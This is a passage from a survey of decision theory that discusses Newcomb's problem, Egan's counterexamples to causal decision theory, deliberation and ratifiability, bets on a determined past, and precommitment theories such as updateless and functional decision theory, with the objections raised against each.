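Schwarz admits that he can't defend his standard without assuming what he wants to prove, and says that Ahmed can't either. He concludes that arguments of this kind "always beg the question".

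Both sides might accept a more neutral rule: compare people whose circumstances differ only in their choices and in whatever those choices make a difference to. This rule excludes comparisons between blue-eyed and green-eyed people. But it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because the two sides can disagree about whether taking one box makes a difference to what is inside. A causal theorist says it doesn't, because the choice does not influence the contents, while an evidential theorist can say it does, because the choice is evidence about them.

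The same difficulty affects a case that Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden published in 2016 to break the deadlock in favor of one-boxers. A perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one it expects you to take. People who take the first crate get a million. A causal theorist can reason that the second crate is never worse than the first, and then, having ruled out the first, that the third is never worse than the second. She takes the third crate and finds it empty. But the predictor left all three crates empty, so she could not have done better given their contents. We can blame her for ending up with nothing only if we have already rejected the causal standard.

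Ahmed challenged the two-boxers' reply in another way, by asking what they mean by an opportunity. He adapted an example from the free will debate, of a type introduced by Harry Frankfurt. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for one candidate. If it occurs, Black will make him vote for the other. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes as Black wants. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote differently.

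In Ahmed's version, Jones can press either of two buttons. One pays $1,000 and the other pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing the second button, Black adds $1 million whichever button Jones presses. Jones takes the $1,000, and the pattern never occurs. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press the second button but no opportunity to press it without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

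A two-boxer can reply that if Jones had pressed the other button, with the past held fixed, he would have got nothing. Ahmed accepts that the two-boxers' reply still holds on this meaning of "opportunity". But someone who uses the word this way must also say that Jones could have voted differently in the original example. Ahmed's argument therefore works only against two-boxers who deny that.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between two game-show contestants, gives two-boxers their own standard of success. Chloe, the two-boxer, proposes judging people by how much their choices add to their wealth. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers face boxes holding $901,000 on average and leave $1,000 behind, while two-boxers face boxes holding $101,000 on average and take all of it.

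Her opponent, Erica, describes a case where following this standard leaves people with less money. One envelope holds $20. The other holds $100 if the predictor, again right 90% of the time, expected you to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. People who take the uncertain envelope average $10 but could have had $20, so they waste $10. People who take the $20 could have averaged $90 from the uncertain envelope, so they waste $70. Chloe's standard therefore favors the uncertain envelope, although those who choose it foreseeably end up with half as much. Chloe accepts this, and neither woman persuades the other.

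### Whether the argument has converted anyone

No decision theorist seems to have said in print that this argument alone made them switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Spohn comes closest, but he also relied on a new model of decisions. Nozick based his published case for giving some weight to evidential reasoning on other grounds.

In the other direction, Wells ends his argument with "I say goodbye to evidential decision theory". He does not say he ever held the theory, so this may only be a lively way of stating his conclusion.

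Lewis made the clearest concession. He wanted Gibbard and Harper's reply to be one that everyone had to accept, but he published a proof that one-boxers could reject it, even though he continued to favor taking both boxes.

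## Counterexamples that made causal decision theorists revise their theory

Lewis called the argument about riches a standoff because each side could reject the other's standard. Causal decision theory would have a more serious problem if it gave advice that its own supporters disliked. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) recalls that examples like the smoking gene converted him and many other philosophers to the theory, then argues that it has fatal counterexamples of its own. Causal decision theorists have been responding to the article since its final version came out in 2007.

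### A button that kills psychopaths

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Suppose his utilities are:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

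Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button would not make him one, so the causal expected value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. Not pressing is worth 0, so by this calculation he should press.

But if he presses, he will think it 95% likely that he is a psychopath. Once he expects to press, the same calculation gives 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85, so he should not press. If he then decides not to press, he can again be confident that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks better.

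Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press the button, because nobody should choose an option they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome unless a small chance of a very good result makes up for the risk. He traces causal decision theory's mistake to the feature that made the theory attractive in the smoking case. It holds fixed a person's initial beliefs about what each act would cause, even when choosing the act would change those beliefs.

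He gives other examples in which people know too much about the future or the past. A time traveler who wants to save a document from the library of Alexandria could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. She may be confident that she has the skill to prevent it, but she knows that the fire happened, so she should smuggle the document out. Someone who hears from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite him should get vaccinated rather than poison the neighbors' dogs. Gallow replies in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such knowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the difficulties are problems for theories of what would happen if you acted differently.

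Egan had no replacement for the theory. He ended his introduction with "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place."

An obvious repair is for Paul to evaluate pressing using the beliefs about its effects that he would have if he pressed. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco shows that this turns causal decision theory into evidential decision theory. The repair replaces the probability of "if I did A, S would happen" with the probability of that statement given A. But whenever someone does A, the statement is true exactly when S happens, so the new probability is P(S | A), which is what evidential decision theory uses. Fusco shows that the same thing happens in Lewis's version of causal decision theory, where acts affect only the chances of outcomes. The repair stops Paul from pressing the button, but it also recommends taking one box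 in Newcomb's problem, which Egan thought was the wrong choice.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) answers that Egan applied the theory too early. Joyce holds that people should act only after taking in all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause. A blackjack player who has seen only one of her two cards can estimate her chances, but she would be foolish to act on that estimate when she can simply look at the other card. Paul also has evidence he has not used. If pressing looks best to him, he is more likely to press, and so more likely to be a psychopath.

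Suppose Paul would think it 4% likely that he is a psychopath if he did not press. He starts out thinking it 5% likely, which implies that he is about 1% likely to press. Pressing is then worth 5, so he becomes more inclined to do it, and this makes him think it more likely that he is a psychopath. By the time he is about 6.6% likely to press, he thinks it 10% likely that he is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, the same as not pressing. If he became any more likely to press, not pressing would look better, and he would become less inclined to press again.

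Joyce concludes that a person who has finished deliberating in cases like this is rightly indifferent, and can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. A problem with this view is that it permits Paul to press the button. According to Egan, opinions differ about some of his examples, but almost everyone thinks pressing the button is irrational. Joyce has to say that people who refuse immediately have made up their minds too soon.

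Arntzenius proposed a similar process of deliberation but ruled out any choice that the person foresees regretting. In his version, decision theory specifies how confident Paul should be that he will press, but not whether he should press. Schwarz describes the related idea that a rational person in Paul's position should remain undecided. This avoids recommending either act, but Paul still has to do something when his time runs out.

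### Ratifiability and regret

Other theorists add Jeffrey's condition that an option should still look best once you suppose that you have decided on it. Neither of Paul's options meets this condition. If he supposes that he will press, not pressing is better by 85. If he supposes that he will not press, pressing is better by 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−90) = 6. A strict version of the condition therefore permits neither option, and a version that applies only when some option meets it gives him no guidance. Letting him choose at random might help, but only if he has a way to do so.

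Newer rules compare the size of these regrets. Paul's regret is 85 if he presses and only 6 if he doesn't, so he should not press. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box should expect that taking both would have paid $1,000 more, while someone who takes both has nothing to regret, so the rules agree with causal decision theory that one should take both. Gallow's theory, which recommended saying "up" in Weatherson's coin game, makes the same comparison when there are two options.

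In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood found Egan's examples compelling and built a theory to accommodate them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. In this benchmark theory, a person scores each option in each state by how far its utility is above or below a benchmark, and weights the scores by the probability of each state given that option. In a simple version, the benchmark is the average utility of the options in that state. Paul's benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he is not. Pressing then scores −42.5 and not pressing −3.

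The drawback is that an option nobody would take can affect the choice between the others. Suppose there is a second button that does nothing if Paul is not a psychopath but kills him slowly, with a utility of −200, if he is. The benchmarks become about −96.7 if he is a psychopath and 3.3 if he is not. Pressing the first button now scores 6.7 and pressing neither scores 0.7, so he should press the first button because the second, worse button is available. We could leave hopeless options out of the average, but we would then need a rule for identifying them.

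### Death's appointment book

Gibbard and Harper had described a similar unstable choice in their 1978 article. Weeks ago, Death predicted whether you would go to Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and wrote down an appointment with you in that city. You will live if you go to the other city, but Death's predictions are almost always right.

Let survival have a utility of 10 and death 0. If you think it 60% likely that Death's book lists Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth 6 and going to Damascus is worth 4. You set off for Aleppo, but as you become sure you are going there, you also become sure Death is waiting there. Deliberation settles only when you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to each is worth 5.

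In 2014 Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the Death in Damascus case, who sells the toss of a fair coin to choose your city. Death can predict whether you will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Suppose survival has a utility of 10 and the merchant's fee has a utility of 1. The coin gives you an even chance of avoiding Death, so buying it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the probability that Death is in Aleppo is a, going to Damascus is worth 10a and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and a causal decision theorist therefore never buys the coin. Yet half of those who buy it survive, while nearly everyone who chooses a city without it dies.

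Comparing regrets gives a reason to buy the coin, because someone who picks a city can expect to regret it by nearly 10, while someone who buys the coin can expect to regret only the fee. Deliberating for longer doesn't give such a reason, because each city is worth 5 once deliberation settles.

In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu objects that the story does not explain how Death can predict people so well but not a coin. The explanation could matter because if Death studies people's habits, for example, someone who can act on a whim might do as well as the coin without paying the fee. After considering several explanations, Lu doubts that buying the coin is clearly right and suggests that causal decision theorists can reasonably refuse it. The objection weakens our intuition about the story but not the calculation. The calculation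 requires only that you believe Death predicts unaided choices well and coins badly, and Newcomb's problem does not explain its predictor either.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

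The seller predicted that the buyer would take one box or neither, so at least one box contains $3. Whatever the buyer believes about her prediction, he must think that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so a causal decision theorist buys it. But the box he buys contains the money only when the seller was wrong, which is 25% of the time, so he pays $1 for a box that contains 75 cents on average.

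This is only an average loss, and he can defend himself as two-boxers do, by saying that he made the better choice given what was in the boxes. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier offer. The day before the sale, with the boxes already filled, the seller offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he expects to lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have kept his money by refusing every offer.

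The buyer pays to stop himself from making a choice that he will think rational at the time. The evidential decision theorist in Wells's case against evidential decision theory also pays to avoid her own later choice. A causal decision theorist who thinks Wells's case proves irrationality can't easily dismiss the buyer's case. Someone who, like Rabinowicz, doubts that exploitation proves irrationality can accept the arithmetic and still hold causal decision theory.

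### Betting on the past

Causal decision theorists can complain that nobody meets predictors like these. Ahmed's next example needs none. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, which says that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she will now take Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
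| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist, so she believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she still acts freely. She can't influence the distant past, and Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so under causal decision theory, she should take Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

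One reply is that the table includes impossible results, since nobody can take Bet 1 when P is true. Without those entries, the choice is between losing $1 and winning $1, and anyone would take Bet 2. But the causal theory needs those entries, because it evaluates an act that Suzie will not perform by holding the past fixed and supposing a small break in the laws of nature just before she acts. So if P is true and she takes Bet 2, taking Bet 1 instead would have won $10.

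She could also deny that determined acts are free, and so deny that decision theory applies to her. Ahmed answers that laws of chance can produce the same problem. Suppose such laws make some fact Q about the past 20% likely if she takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose an average of 20 cents, and people who take Bet 2 win an average of 20 cents.

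The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many people are happy to take two boxes. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them agreed, but denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. So the example seems to have changed what they thought their theory implied, without making them give it up. Ahmed had argued in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against the theory.

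In *Newcomb University*, Elga (2020) uses a short play to suggest that reactions to such stories may be unreliable. A causal decision theorist keeps touching electrical outlets that have predicted whether he will touch them. Touching one always spares him something worse or gives him something nicer, but he gets a shock every time. An evidential decision theorist gets ready to shock a visitor, because that would be good evidence that the visitor escaped twenty shocks last week. Both characters look irrational, but their choices have the same structure, so we should distrust our reaction to at least one of them.

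### A causal decision theorist's confession

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, did not try to explain away the problem about the past. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that it affects a whole family of theories. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that you think more likely true than false. You face one of two problems:

1. You raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right.
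2. H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that you raise your hand. You get a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small prize for keeping your hand down.

In Problem 1, it seems obvious that you should endorse D. In Problem 2, you can't change what happened in 1900, so a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down, just as she takes the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

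The proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging its possible outcomes, using the probabilities you have when you suppose that you choose it. The theories of Jeffrey, Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis all work this way. Call the probabilities:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

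The zeros are there because if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. Endorsing D is right with probability a, and denying it is right with probability d + f. A theory favors endorsing D in Problem 1 only if a > d + f, so a must be greater than d. It favors keeping your hand down in Problem 2, however small the small prize is, only if H is no more likely if you raise your hand than if you don't. That means a + b ≤ d, so a can't be greater than d, and no theory in the family can give both answers.

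Schwarz (2014) explains in *Decision-making under determinism* why determinism is a problem for causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist holds fixed whatever she can't influence, including the past and the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, they and the past together determine what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still compare different choices.

Elga considers ways to give up each assumption and finds drawbacks to all of them. He does not pick one, and he admits that the appeal of each assumption "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

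### Replies to Elga

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions the assumption that you use the same probabilities in both problems. The prizes affect what you expect to do, and therefore what you think an accurate predictor predicted or the laws of nature imply you will do. In her example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected you to go there. If you start out 75% sure that you will stay, the expected value of Hoboken is $7.50 and that of Secaucus is $3.75. This makes you more confident that you will stay, which raises the expected value of Hoboken further.

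In another problem, you have $20 in the bank if the predictor expected you to stay, and you can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is now better by $5 whatever you believe, so you become sure that you will go. You start the two problems with the same beliefs but finish with different ones. In Elga's two problems, a person's probabilities can also diverge before she acts. If she faces both problems at once, the combined prizes create a new problem, which need not have the structure of Newcomb's.

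Fusco's reply works only if a person can raise her confidence in either act at will. It also doesn't help in Suzie's case, because Bet 1 is $9 better whatever she comes to believe about P. In 2016 Joyce had denied that such cases are real decisions, since one of the options is impossible if determinism is true. Jeffrey had eventually said something similar about Newcomb's problem.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* changes the theory itself. It proposes that a person should evaluate each option using evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts beyond her influence settle her act, and using causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't. She should then average the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws settle her act, so she should follow evidential decision theory and take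 Bet 2.

Kment also shows that holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary is not enough. Suzie would choose correctly in her bet if she reasoned this way, but someone could offer her a different bet, on whether the laws of nature, combined with the actual state of the world yesterday, guarantee that she takes Bet 2. The same reasoning would then lead her to take the losing bet.

The drawback of Kment's theory is that the causal version of dominance no longer always holds. On his theory, someone certain that facts beyond her influence determine what she does should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and someone certain that they don't should take both. Few people expect their views on determinism to affect how they should bet. Kment does not claim to have solved Egan's cases.

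Sandgren and Williamson stay closer to the causal theory. They ignore outcomes that would require a break in the laws, which removes the two results Suzie could never get. According to Elga, they need a further change to deal with bets on the laws themselves. Calum McNamara's *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (2024) keeps the idea that an act's effects are what matter, but makes the reading of statements about what would happen if you acted differently depend on context. Elga had considered this kind of approach and thought it would be hard to say which reading applies to which decision.

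### Who gave up the causal view

Fusco wrote in her article on Egan's repair that his point was "widely discussed and widely accepted", and named Joyce as a prominent dissenter. Yet the clearest example of someone who held causal decision theory and gave it up because of such cases is Egan himself. Ahmed also rejects the theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) rejects both causal and evidential decision theory, but there is no sign that such cases converted any of the three.

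More theorists kept the causal view but changed its rule. The seven who did so are Arntzenius, Wedgwood, Gallow, Fusco, Sandgren, Williamson and McNamara, while Kment kept about half of the view. Wedgwood's case is the best documented, because he names Egan's examples as the reason for his new theory. Others thought causal decision theory needed no new rule. Joyce said Egan had misapplied the theory. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* (Cantwell 2010) argued that Egan described the choice differently from the way the theory does. Cantwell granted, however, that the theory can recommend acts that look worse once chosen. Bales (2020) defended the theory by appealing to the nature of intentions.

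These numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field, because philosophers who are unmoved by the examples have nothing to publish, unlike those with a new rule. It is also unclear how much a theory can change before it stops being causal. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 for a counterfactual decision theory that he considered different from causal decision theory and better. Gallow replied in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two are the same.

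Most of the revised rules still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the PhilPapers surveys would not have detected these changes. The theorists revised their theory to protect that verdict. Egan also kept the verdict, but he gave up the theory without having a replacement. Savage, by contrast, admitted to Fellner that his axioms were unsatisfactory but kept them because he knew of nothing much better.

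## Choosing a decision procedure in advance

After Egan's examples, some theorists revised causal decision theory's account of how a person should compare acts. Others think it is a mistake to start with acts. They ask which decision procedure a person would do best to have, and then tell her to do whatever it recommends. Spencer explains that they take rationality to apply first to dispositions to choose, rather than to choices, as the orthodox view holds.

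### A ride out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known example in the 1980s. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he is good at telling whether people mean what they promise. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%.

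If she is someone who will pay, her average loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If she is someone who won't, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Being someone who will pay is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Once she reaches the city, though, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. A causal decision theorist therefore refuses to pay. So does an evidential decision theorist, because she already knows she is safe and paying would give her no further evidence of it. If they can foresee this, neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind.

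Both would sign a contract in the desert that forced them to pay in the city. Signing would cause the driver to trust them, so even the causal theorist has a reason to sign. McClennen's resolute choosers would pay without a contract, but the causal theorist needs one because she expects to change her mind once she reaches the city.

### Why the date matters

A causal theorist who expects to meet many predictors could save herself the trouble of separate contracts by adopting a new procedure for all of them. Suppose she does this on Tuesday, and on Friday she will face two Newcomb problems. One predictor studied her and filled its box on Monday, and the other will do so on Wednesday. Each is right 90% of the time. If q is her probability that Monday's box contains the million, the causal values on Tuesday are:

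| | Adopt one-boxing | Adopt two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Box filled on Monday | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Box filled on Wednesday | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A causal decision theorist choosing a procedure on Tuesday should adopt one that takes both boxes from a predictor that made its prediction on Monday, but only one box from a predictor that will make its prediction on Wednesday. Soares and Fallenstein, among others, have pointed out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that causal decision theory recommends replacing itself for future problems but not for those already under way. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) adds that she would still take both boxes from Monday's predictor even if it had foreseen everything she would think on Tuesday.

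Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a predictor that makes its prediction before the person is born. A causal theorist can't bind herself early enough to influence that prediction, so the procedure she would choose depends on when the prediction was made. An evidential theorist can still regard one-boxing as good news about what the box contains, and she would bind herself to two-boxing only if she already knew the contents.

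Committing in advance also separates two problems that look alike at the moment of choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky imagined offering a causal theorist two contracts. The first, offered before the predictor studies her, commits her to one-boxing. The second, offered before a cancer has spread, commits her to not smoking, although smoking does not cause the cancer. She would sign the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. A person might therefore take one box and still smoke, a combination that neither standard theory recommends.

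### From a good disposition to a good act

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that someone can rationally pay the driver without a contract. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes his test for dispositions, which is the first step of the argument:

1. A disposition is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would if she had any other disposition.
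2. The disposition to keep promises like the hitchhiker's passes this test.
3. If a disposition is rational, the acts that express it are rational.
4. So it is rational to pay the driver.

Parfit rejected the third step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a robber who threatens to kill a man's family unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though it makes him act irrationally. Similarly, the hitchhiker might have good reason to become someone who pays, though paying would still be irrational.

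Gauthier's supporters can answer that the drugged man can't reason at all, while the hitchhiker pays with a clear head and can explain why. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish the third step as a general principle, because they still need to explain why a rational disposition makes the clear-headed acts it produces rational.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) turns Parfit's point into a positive view. A causal theorist can judge both acts and kinds of people by their effects. Cheating a partner may then be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is someone who cooperates. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing out the queen too early.

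### Binding without a contract

Meacham's proposal began as a reply to a 2004 defense of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave Eden, a loss of 10.

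Eve is better off accepting each piece she is offered. It gives her a little more apple and can't make her lose Eden, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and could stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. Meacham answers that Eve faces a different problem when she has a contract, so a theory that leads to disaster without one gets no credit for doing well with one. Similarly, we don't excuse a theory's bad advice because it wouldn't hurt someone who knew everything.

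He then describes a rule that gives people the benefits of binding without the contract. A comprehensive strategy, C, assigns an act to every decision problem a person could face. In the evidential version, its value is

Σ P₀(w | C) × u₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and P₀ and u₀ are the person's initial probabilities and utilities. A causal version uses the probability that w would come about if she followed C. She should find the best strategy and perform the act it assigns to her present situation. She needs no willpower and need not have made a plan, because the rule applies even if she has never thought about strategies before.

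This "cohesive" rule has odd results of its own. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. It is also unclear which initial probabilities the rule should use. Using those a person had as a baby seems arbitrary, so Meacham preferred those she should have had before seeing any evidence. He claimed only that such rules deserve more attention, and allowed that a standard theory might still be best overall.

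### Policies and earlier beliefs

Wei Dai proposed a similar idea, updateless decision theory, on the forum LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to each possible observation, and judges the policy by the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

A policy chosen in advance can still take later evidence into account. MacAskill's objection is that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, and then finds out that she prefers hummus, surely should not choose avocado because of her earlier beliefs. Abram Demski, who has worked on theories of this kind, replied that the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like. Suppose she first thought it 60% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that getting her favorite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.6, and choosing her favorite is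 worth 1. In ordinary cases like this, the best policy uses the evidence just as a standard theory would. The two differ when someone else's behavior depends on what she would do after seeing the evidence.

In an interview about decision theory, the AI researcher Paul Christiano separates this issue from the dispute between causal and evidential theories. A person can combine either kind of theory with judging acts by present beliefs or policies by earlier ones, which gives four positions on Newcomb's problem:

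| | Judge acts by present beliefs | Judge policies by earlier beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes, whether closed or transparent | One box in either version, if the prediction was still to come |
| Evidential | One box if it is closed, both if it is transparent | One box in either version |

### The functional rule

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory under which a person should pay the driver and the right choice does not depend on when a prediction was made. In their functional decision theory, a person treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

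Yudkowsky and Soares's main illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are working, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. If we imagine one giving a different answer because the sum was different, we should imagine the other changing too. By contrast, if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think the connection between an accurate predictor and the person it predicts is like the one between the calculators' answers, while the connection between a gene and smoking is more like the one between their colors.

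They state the causal and functional rules in the same notation. Let x be what a person has observed, V the value of the outcome, P her probabilities and G a diagram of what depends on what. The operation "do" sets one variable and changes only the things that depend on it. She should choose the act a that maximizes

- Causal: E(V | do(act = a), x)
- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The causal rule changes what her body does but not the prediction. The functional rule changes her decision function's output for the input x, which changes both her act and any accurate prediction of it.

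Now apply the functional rule to Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, with transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees two full boxes. It is right 99% of the time, and if she sees an empty box she will take the $1,000. The functional calculation is:

| Output on seeing two full boxes | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected value |
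|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She should therefore leave the $1,000, even though she can see the million and knows it will not vanish. When she imagines taking both, she imagines a world in which the box would probably have been empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange but point out that the problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In both, someone gives a person a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they expect that person to give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, yet think it silly to leave the $1,000 in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference lies in how vividly each story presents the money, or in our feeling that it is wrong to betray a rescuer. The second suggestion could equally help their opponents, because if that feeling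 explains why paying seems right, the hitchhiker's case doesn't support leaving money in a box.

Proponents of the functional rule also argue from the value of information. An evidential theorist who expected transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that seeing the million would lead her to take both. Someone following the functional rule has no reason to avoid looking. The woman with Ellsberg's urn also had a reason to avoid information, and critics treated that as a serious fault in theories of ambiguity.

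### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's strongest counterexample has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected you to take the right box, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

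Under the functional rule, you should take the left box. If your decision function output "left", the predictor's simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. You would avoid the $100 fee in exchange for a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, which is a good trade unless burning is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. But you can see the bomb, so you know what each choice will bring. MacAskill proposes Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that when you are certain of each act's result, you should choose the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy it.

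Wolfgang Schwarz, whose textbook contains the exam student example, makes the same objection with a smaller sum in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

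Demski replies that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it. The story of the bomb includes an error rate, so it includes the far more common cases in which people who would take the left box find it empty. Taking the left box is best when judged over all those cases. This explains why someone might want to be a person who takes the left box, but MacAskill asks about the rare person who is looking at the bomb.

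A defender can also point out that the hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays, so anyone who thinks she should pay can't use the principle against the functional rule. MacAskill can accept this, since he thinks only that she should be the kind of person who pays, not that she should pay.

Another reply is that the story does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw the same note and bomb, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking the left box causes the predictor to leave out the bomb, so even a causal theorist might take that box. But this changes the case MacAskill intended, in which you are certain that you are the person and that the bomb will kill you.

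### When two things compute the same function

The functional rule also requires a fact about which things compute the same function as the person deciding, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing on both calculators, they compute different functions. If it means the opposite on the foreign one, they compute the same function but write the answers differently. The machine itself does not determine which interpretation is correct.

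Many predictors would not run anything like the person's decision function. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might paint the open box in someone's favorite color. The functional rule then seems to recommend taking both boxes, even if the predictor is highly accurate. Demski suggested that the rule's supporters could accept this. But the original intuition for one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor worked, so the theory would lose much of its appeal. MacAskill adds that if a simple predictor gradually became more sophisticated, the recommendation would have to change suddenly at some point.

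Schwarz worries about supposing that the function has a different output. If its output is "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to be "two boxes", and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. We could conclude that the closed box would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square. Schwarz also asks whether changing the function's output for one problem would change it for others. If it would, someone might have to choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

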